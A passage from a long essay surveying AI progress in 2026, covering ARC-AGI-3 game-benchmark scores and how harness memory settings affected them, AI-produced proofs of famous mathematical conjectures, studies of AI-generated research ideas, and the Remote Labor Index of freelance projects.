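The same release announced a change to the baseline, h, which at launch was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. Luck could affect that number, because in at least one level an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. The foundation replaced the second-best player with the median player among those who completed each level, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

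### Scores below 1%

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for xAI's Grok 4.20. The paper's April version has slightly different figures, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%.

The later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. A system could get 0.43% by matching the human baseline on the first level of five six-level games and failing every other level in the 55-game set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games, along with their written reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

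The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a target shown at the top left of the screen by turning a bucket to the right position and then dipping it. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

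Comparisons with known games also misled the models. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A mistake like this wastes more than one action, because the model goes on to test things that would matter in Breakout. The o3 model had likewise stuck to its first hypothesis in the Microsoft diagnosis benchmark.

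A model could also win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the character it controlled. The level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, out of about 3.6% available for the first of seven levels.

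The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 formed a theory quickly and kept to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories but had trouble settling on one. In the game ar25, it correctly described a mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize had to use a different test mode to get the model's reasoning, so the GPT-5.5 recordings may not exactly match the play behind its official score.

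These failures seem to strongly support the critics. The models could see what had changed on the screen and could reason well in other settings, but they chose poor experiments and drew the wrong lessons from them. However, earlier results from Duke University suggested that the networks were capable of more. Researchers there had built a harness that let a model write code to search the record of its past moves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in a version of the game tr87, but the score stayed at zero in bp35.

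The foundation took this contrast as evidence that a harness designed around familiar games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. But neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the Duke researchers had worked with, so the results fit better with a harness that helped in some unfamiliar games and not in others.

### What the harness threw away

After its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8%, OpenAI looked into the low scores and described two problems with the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the moves and some brief notes. It also removed the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

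One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 screens. Opus 4.7 needed nearly that many actions for the first level of ka59 alone. A model working under these limits would soon be unable to see its early experiments, and it would also have lost the reasoning that led to them.

OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long conversation instead of cutting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

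According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted these settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to all its customers. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction is sensible because people playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a model that keeps its reasoning is more comparable to them than one that starts again each turn.

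Lost reasoning is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's poor results. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's models already had.

Scores were also rising on the official harness, where Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. It expressed some of the games as algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The foundation attributed the improvement to better reasoning.

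Training on similar games could also explain the improvement. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on such games, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's results come from only a few games, but they are what we would expect if part of the improvement came from training on similar games.

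### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same 55 private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form the testers can't read, and compacts long conversations.

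OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before replying. The foundation tested Astra at all six levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper, because a model that has kept its earlier work doesn't have to repeat it. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

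The adapter probably helps in other ways besides keeping the private reasoning. With effort set to none, there should be little or no reasoning to keep, but the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the long record of moves may account for much of that gain. Oddly, in the Standard harness, the model scored half as much on low effort as on none. This is possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does some of its reasoning in private and then loses it. The foundation didn't test either explanation.

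Memory explains only part of the rise. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but as Constantin noted, those figures come from different harnesses. Even when OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so Astra must also have been a much better player.

In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought even a successful AI system would have to explore more than a person.

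The comparison somewhat favours Astra. The human testers were paid to finish games within a limited session, not to save actions, so it often made more sense for them to press a key and see what it did than to think for a minute first. Astra could reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus for finishing.

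Astra kept track of games in its notes. In the game s5i5, which has mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10 in sequence. Another note matched each control to the coordinates of the cell that operated it. In wa30, a note recorded the turn, the character's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. The foundation had seen other models write notes like these, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

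The notes are relevant to Marcus's argument that networks need symbols. Astra produced a small symbolic language for each game and used it to plan, without anyone adding a separate symbolic component. Marcus could fairly reply that this confirms that symbols are useful. But the result counts against the stronger view that a neural network can't come up with suitable symbols by itself.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others for fighting and for predicting where the patrols would go. Another compared its predictions with what happened. A similar check could have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, where it kept its theory about clicking after winning by luck.

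### The December results

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives new scores for three commercial models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 thus holds the record on the Standard harness. The gap between harnesses also appears in Gemini's results, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

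The competition uses the 55 fully private games, and winning entries must be open source and run without an internet connection. The research company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Fields Model, an Austrian non-profit project, finished 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs and almost 12 points ahead of a team from NVIDIA, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. None of the 4,923 teams won the $700,000 grand prize.

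Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in August 2025, with 12.58%. That entry used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of them as it could in the hope of winning by chance. The 2026 score of 72.56% isn't directly comparable, because the preview had only three hidden games. Competition entries are also purpose-built, so the 2026 score is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a commercial model would be. It does show that good play no longer depends on access to the largest companies' models.

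A team including Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, won first place for research papers. Their method lets a model use code to search a complete history of its observations and actions.

### Asking by acting

Soon after the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

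The result is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can decide for itself what to find out. Astra had no list of hypotheses and no formula for choosing experiments, which Llama 4 Scout had needed in Battleship. It also took few actions, so blind trial and error is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI, like Anthropic, could see the format before it released its model, so training on similar games may have taught Astra what kinds of rules to expect. But the private games differ from the public ones by design, so such training would have had to teach it something fairly general about exploring.

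Finding things out by experiment is still much easier in these games than in most of the world. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. One trial can establish what a key does, while a doctor or scientist often has to repeat a test or allow for error. Experiments take little effort and can sometimes be undone, and apart from choosing where to click, the player has few possible actions. Every level also has a goal that its designer fixed and that people have reached. The player has to discover this goal but never has to decide whether it is worth pursuing. Because the level ends automatically when the player succeeds, the games barely test knowing when to stop asking questions, a common weakness in the medical and logic tests.

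The difference between the harnesses shows that scores in March were below 1% partly because the models had no way to keep earlier observations and ideas. Adding one is a level 2 change. It was reasonable at the time to read those scores as a sign that language models could not explore, but a model that chooses good tests and then loses the results, or its reasons for running them, will also look like a poor investigator. Nobody has published a comparison with GPT-5.5's reasoning intact, so we don't know how much better it would have done.

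A critic can point out that even Claude Fable 5.2 falls almost 19 points short on the Standard harness, although it can write down anything there. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Deciding what to record is a real skill that people need on any long project, but it is different from choosing the next experiment. The adapter results suggest that the best models now choose experiments well in games of this kind.

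### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to test an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation. In September, the foundation said it was looking at ways to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

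Open-ended tasks will be harder to score than the games, where a program can detect when a player has completed a level and easily count the actions. An open-ended task may have good solutions that its designers never thought of, so the test will need another way to recognise them. It will also need a way to distinguish new ideas from ones the model found in its training data.

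## Research, from proving stated conjectures to proposing new questions

The player in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out a game's goal, which a designer has already set. Researchers also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing. In 2026, AI systems became far better at answering research questions, most of all in mathematics. There is much less evidence that they can choose good questions, and reports of famous proofs often omit who chose the problem.

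### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until one unit covered several steps. Suppose that a unit is five steps long. Most points then have 12 others at distance one. Four of these lie straight along the rows and columns, and eight lie at offsets such as three steps across and four up, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes nearly 6n pairs. If a unit is √325 steps long, most points have 24 such neighbours, which makes nearly 12n pairs. The number per point can keep rising as the grid grows, but only very slowly. The best grids have about

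n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), for infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a trillion points, n^0.014 is only about 1.5, but as n grows, n^1.014 eventually exceeds the number of pairs in the old grids.

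The construction generalises an algebraic explanation of why each point in the grid has 12 neighbours. A point a steps across and b steps up corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. 5 is prime among the ordinary integers, but it factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) among the Gaussian integers. Multiplying 2 + i by itself gives 3 + 4i, which is as far from zero as 5. If a number has more factors like these, they can be recombined in more ways, and each way gives another direction at the same distance.

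OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but their connection to distances in the plane came as a great surprise.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, names one person who ran the model and two who verified the proof. Outside mathematicians then checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". He thought it showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than anyone had suspected.

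People chose the problem. Erdős posed it, and OpenAI included it in a collection of Erdős problems for testing a new general-purpose model. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a harness to search through proof strategies. The model chose the number systems and the tools. It also chose to look for a counterexample, unless OpenAI's prompt suggested it. That choice was unusual because most experts believed the conjecture.

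### Equations that nearly fit together

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, concerns systems of simple equations. Each equation gives the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around at some number p. With p = 3, for example, take

x1 − x2 = 1
x2 − x3 = 1
x1 − x3 = 2

Setting x3 to 0 forces x2 to be 1 and x1 to be 2, and all three equations hold. If the last equation had 0 instead of 2, no values could satisfy all three, because the first two add up to 2.

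When all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by setting one unknown and working out the others from it. When only 99% can hold, this method fails, because nobody knows which equations to leave out, and using even one of them gives wrong values for the unknowns that follow. The conjecture states that, for a large enough p, it is then NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of the equations. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a vast range of other problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

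Computer scientists use a technique called semidefinite programming to find approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The conjecture matters because, if it is true, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than this technique does is NP-hard.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Moshkovitz, who is Aaronson's wife, found the write-up bewildering but said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

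The construction is a code, a long and redundant way of writing down a message. Proofs of this kind translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new form. The code lets a test detect cheating by reading only a few entries. Here the test can read only two entries at a time, because each equation links two unknowns.

Earlier attempts relied on two existing codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck with both. The Hadamard Code has an entry for every selection of the message's bits, recording whether the selected bits add up to an odd or an even number. A natural two-entry test is the noise test, which changes the selection slightly and checks that the entry stays the same. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of being added to or removed from the selection. The entry then changes 1% of the time if the message contains a single 1, but about 43% of the time if it contains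 a hundred 1s, so even a flawless Hadamard Code often fails the test.

Moshkovitz describes the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". Aaronson (2026) says in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the code is based on a tree and avoids the limitations of both older codes. The proof also had to show that no bad set of values could pass the test often enough to matter. Moshkovitz lectured on the proof for three hours in November without reaching that part.

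OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the day after the release, Aaronson thought almost nobody had understood any of OpenAI's new proofs. By the end of the month, Moshkovitz had worked through this proof with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra, and experts were writing clearer versions.

A research paper has to be readable as well as correct, and OpenAI's model did poorly on readability. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a blog post gathered by Planet Musings (2026), called most of the papers in the October release long, technical and extremely difficult to read. For instance, the release included a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and a much simpler 49-page proof of a slightly weaker result.

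Even so, these proofs are very strong evidence against the claim that deep learning cannot synthesise. They also undermine LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) reports a later Lean proof, of the full Riemann hypothesis, and the shortest version it mentions has 76,000 lines. If each line had an independent 0.1% chance of an unfixable error, the chance of a correct proof would be about one in 10^33. But Lean reports errors, so a model can correct them, though most work outside mathematics has no such checker.

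### How many famous problems have fallen

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong user djbinder (2026), looks beyond the unit distance and Unique Games proofs, which could be rare successes picked out for publicity. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and then checks which have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

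Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. Some observers have suspected that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Discussing OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, Strassler said that finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that none exists. But a counterexample can still be hard to construct. The unit distance result needed an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that every one of them works.

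Counting mentions is a reasonable way to measure how much mathematicians care about a problem. Some papers that mention a conjecture would gain from a proof of it. According to one mathematician cited in Planet Musings, hundreds of papers contain results that the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis improves. The method favours old problems with well-known names, though, since a new problem has had little time to attract mentions.

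This bias makes the ranking useless for measuring how well a system formulates questions. A person stated every problem on the list, and many others judged it worth discussing, so a system could solve all 100 without posing a question of its own. A brilliant question that a system posed yesterday would have no mentions and would not appear on the list. Mention counts could eventually measure AI-posed questions, but only after mathematicians have had years to take them up or ignore them.

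The Erdős problems have the same limitation, because a system that solves one benefits from Erdős's talent for choosing questions. He posed thousands of them, many easy to state and hard to answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from these problems.

The October release depended even more on lists. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The results filled 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, with an average of three hours of computing per solution. The prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. OpenAI had therefore decided which problems the model should work on and how readily it should give up. OpenAI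 later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected to the whole exercise in *Slopocalypse* (2026). He argued that mathematicians get credit for solving known problems because solutions are a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI had exploited the proxy. Khot and Moshkovitz spent weeks studying the Unique Games proof because they expected to learn from it, so the proxy seems to have worked fairly well there. It probably works less well for hundreds of proofs that nobody has time to read.

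### Choices made inside a problem

Solving a problem that somebody else has stated still involves formulating some questions. Proving the Unique Games Conjecture required working out what earlier attempts lacked, which turned out to be a code that a two-entry test could check. As far as the published accounts go, OpenAI's model found that code without being told to look for one. This is harder than picking a missing fact from the 38 options in QuestBench, because nobody had written the options down.

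Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude divided the choices differently when they proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that he had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and had guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then went further than he had. Among other things, it suggested repeating a key operation √X times for a sum of length X, or 1,000 times for a sum of length a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

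Alpöge's account suggests that a person chose the problem and the general approach, while Claude made important decisions along the way. But credit is hard to divide after a long collaboration. The research group Epoch AI keeps a benchmark of open problems and counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It refused to count one solution after an author said that clearly separating the human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible.

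The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good example of how researchers formulate a new problem. Computer scientists wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes/no questions about typical data with far fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis could not settle this, so they looked for a different question whose answer would. Researchers already knew that if a quantum algorithm looks at the data T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the data. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it.

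If that is true, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one. It finds the most influential bit, reads it, substitutes its value into the polynomial and repeats. When no influential bit remains, the polynomial is nearly constant and the computer can give the answer. For most data, this takes only moderately more looks than the quantum algorithm needed. The conjecture turned a question about quantum computers into one about polynomials, and it attracted mathematicians with little interest in quantum computing.

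In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture, obtained by running its own harness on an internal Claude model. The proof shows that the most influential bit in a polynomial of degree d has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release had not included the conjecture, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. AI supplied the proof, but people had recognised 17 years earlier that they needed this result.

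### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best-known direct tests of AI's research ideas come from work on language models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers for a blind comparison of human and AI proposals. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced others on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal their source. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed them.

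The reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. They rated the AI proposals slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favoured the AI. Most of the human participants thought of an idea on the spot for the study, and researchers usually put their best ideas into their own work. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic and ranked them, but only about 200 were distinct, so generating more soon stopped producing anything new. Si and colleagues had also chosen the topics and limited the ideas to ways of prompting language models, and the AI chose what to propose within those limits.

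In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 expert researchers. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the assigned idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, which closed the gap seen in the proposals. The human ideas now scored higher on many of these measures. Random assignment matters because the more skilled researchers might otherwise have picked the human ideas. With only 43 projects, the reversed rankings are less certain than the larger fall in the AI scores.

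Reviewers can rate a research proposal highly because they have to imagine its results. For example, a proposal might have a model write three objections to its own answer and then revise it. This sounds sensible, but testing may show that it uses four times as much computing and does no better than taking the most common of four ordinary answers. Reviewers would have to guess this from the proposal, although they could read it in a table once the paper was finished.

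The fall in novelty scores is odder, because trying an idea does not change how new it is. Reviewers may have realised that a method was close to an existing one only after seeing the details. Selection could also have contributed. If the AI system's ranking favoured proposals that only sounded original, and human reviewers did too, the winning proposals would have looked better than they were.

These results no longer show what current AI can do, because the ideas came from a 2024 model, but they are still a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas. The same problem arose in medicine, where a consultation could seem thorough to an actor playing the patient even if the doctor had missed the decisive question.

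### Conjectures that AI poses

AI systems have already posed mathematical conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI had sometimes handled the whole process, from proposing a conjecture to checking the proof, with little help from people. Some of the new AI results at the time were comparable to work in professional journals, but none was a major breakthrough.

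A conjecture that a system poses and then quickly proves is weak evidence of good judgement. A program can produce endless true statements, for example by listing prime numbers, and a proof checker such as Lean will accept all of them. Finding a statement that would be useful to know is harder, and Lean can't check for usefulness. Training a model on proofs is easier than training it on questions because Lean can check each attempted proof immediately.

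Some mathematicians think the deepest contributions come even earlier, in the definitions. A good definition lets people ask questions they previously had no way to state. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a paper of his own that other researchers have cited dozens of times. He says its real innovation was two definitions rather than the theorem they led to, and the language he introduced was later used in a 700-page book.

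The new code in the Unique Games proof may turn out to be an AI contribution of this kind. Moshkovitz already thinks some smaller ingredients of the proof are interesting in their own right. But OpenAI's model created the code to settle Khot's question, and whether the code leads to new questions depends on what people and other AI systems do with it.

The unit distance result led to new work almost immediately. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026), Aaronson describes a further counterexample that Sawin and others constructed in May. The AI proof directly inspired this work, but people did almost all of it. People also found both the question it answered and the one it left open, which was whether a similar counterexample exists among sets of integers.

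Defector's columnist worries that this process will break down. Mathematicians have usually discovered new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and the struggle also taught them which directions were promising. If AI solves the old conjectures in a few hours each, people may not produce new ones fast enough. The sequel to the unit distance proof suggests that people can also find new questions in an answer, if they understand it. An unreadable 199-page proof is less likely to lead them to new questions, so the poor writing in the October release may matter more than it seems.

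In a June IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao predicted "big mathematics", in which large groups split up complex tasks, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. The Unique Games proof, which came four months later, does not fit this division well, because its most creative part was the new code. OpenAI divided the work differently in May, writing that "people choose the problems that matter". People did choose the problems behind the major results of 2026, but that doesn't show that AI would choose badly, because companies have mostly given their models a list of problems.

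### From an intuition to a question

The most encouraging evidence on choosing questions is anecdotal and comes from physicists. In another post on Planet Musings, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology writes that turning a physical intuition into a well-defined question was often harder than proving a statement. For example, physicists use random operations to model chaotic systems, but someone has to decide what would make that model a good one.

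The student tried Claude Opus 5.5 on problems of this kind, including some where the first conjecture might have been completely wrong. The model searched the literature and suggested other theories that might fit, and it did this much better than any earlier model the student had used. A person still supplied the puzzling observation and judged the suggestions. But revising a bad question is a large part of research, and the student's report suggests that AI has become useful for it.

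Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used AI to find problems for a method he already had. According to Strassler, Schwartz first used Claude to solve new classes of integrals important in particle physics. He then had AI look for other areas of science where the same integrals appear, and worked with experts in those areas on dozens of projects. Schwartz himself decided to look in other areas, the AI found places where the method might help, and the experts could tell whether anyone needed the answer.

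Tests of this ability are far less developed than tests of calculation. The student describes a recent benchmark of 50 theoretical physics problems. The newest models had largely solved it by the time its creators published it. The creators acknowledged that it is hard to write tasks with checkable answers that test whether a model can work out which research questions are feasible and well defined. Even the calculation problems were difficult to prepare, and nine of the creators' own 50 solutions turned out to be wrong.

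Proposing a new physical theory is harder still. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. People have tried for decades without success, so the failure is weak evidence about AI in particular. Strassler adds that even a system that invented seven such theories could not find out by thought alone which one describes our universe. Someone would have to choose an experiment that distinguishes them and carry it out.

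Some AI-generated hypotheses in biology have been tested experimentally. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which several Gemini agents propose and criticise hypotheses, then rank them in a tournament. In one trial, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia. Experts narrowed the list, and some of the drugs inhibited cancer cells in laboratory dishes. This is an early step, since most drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments.

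In another trial, researchers at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They already knew from unpublished experiments that the DNA takes tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and that these tails let it enter new hosts. The system ranked this explanation first, but the material it received included an earlier paper by the same group about how this DNA takes virus tails, which gave part of the answer. People had chosen the disease in the first trial and the question in the second. The system chose which explanations were worth testing, much as MAI-DxO chose tests for a patient, but without a fixed list of diseases to consult.

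## Professional projects delivered from a client's brief

A proof checker such as Lean can verify that an AI system's proof is complete. No comparable check exists for an advertisement or a bathroom design, which is finished when the client accepts it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses acceptance as the standard for a benchmark of 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed the benchmark.

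### Buying old jobs

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, who had completed an average of 89 jobs there, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They added some projects from other sources and removed unsuitable ones. Each remaining project includes a client's brief, the input files and the version a professional delivered. The median time the professionals took was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. A few very large projects raised the mean time to 28.9 hours.

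Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, so scores on an ordinary sample of freelance work would probably be higher. But they also made the test easier by leaving out work that needs contact with the client or a team. They made sure that every brief contained enough information, and told the agents not to ask questions. The index therefore tests synthesis after most of the question formulation has been done. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, tests question formulation separately in HiL-Bench, where agents have to recognise missing information and ask for it. By October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 had scored 79.7% on HiL-Bench and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%.

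Three evaluators judge each submission by majority vote. Each reads the brief, looks at the professional's version and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. Small flaws don't count against the AI if the professional's work has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

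The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 94.2% (0.97² + 0.03²) expected if two people each rejected 97% of submissions at random. The audits are more reassuring, because the researchers rechecked every accepted submission and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects.

In October 2025, Manus, the best of the first six agents, produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The other agents' rates were between 0.8% and 2.1%. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, which is less per project than the average.

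Scores have risen quickly since then. The July figure below comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the October figure comes from Scale Labs. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported the latest figure, from the 10 November leaderboard, in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

| Date | Best system | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
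| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure corresponds to 99 projects. Opus 5.5, in second place, had 51.

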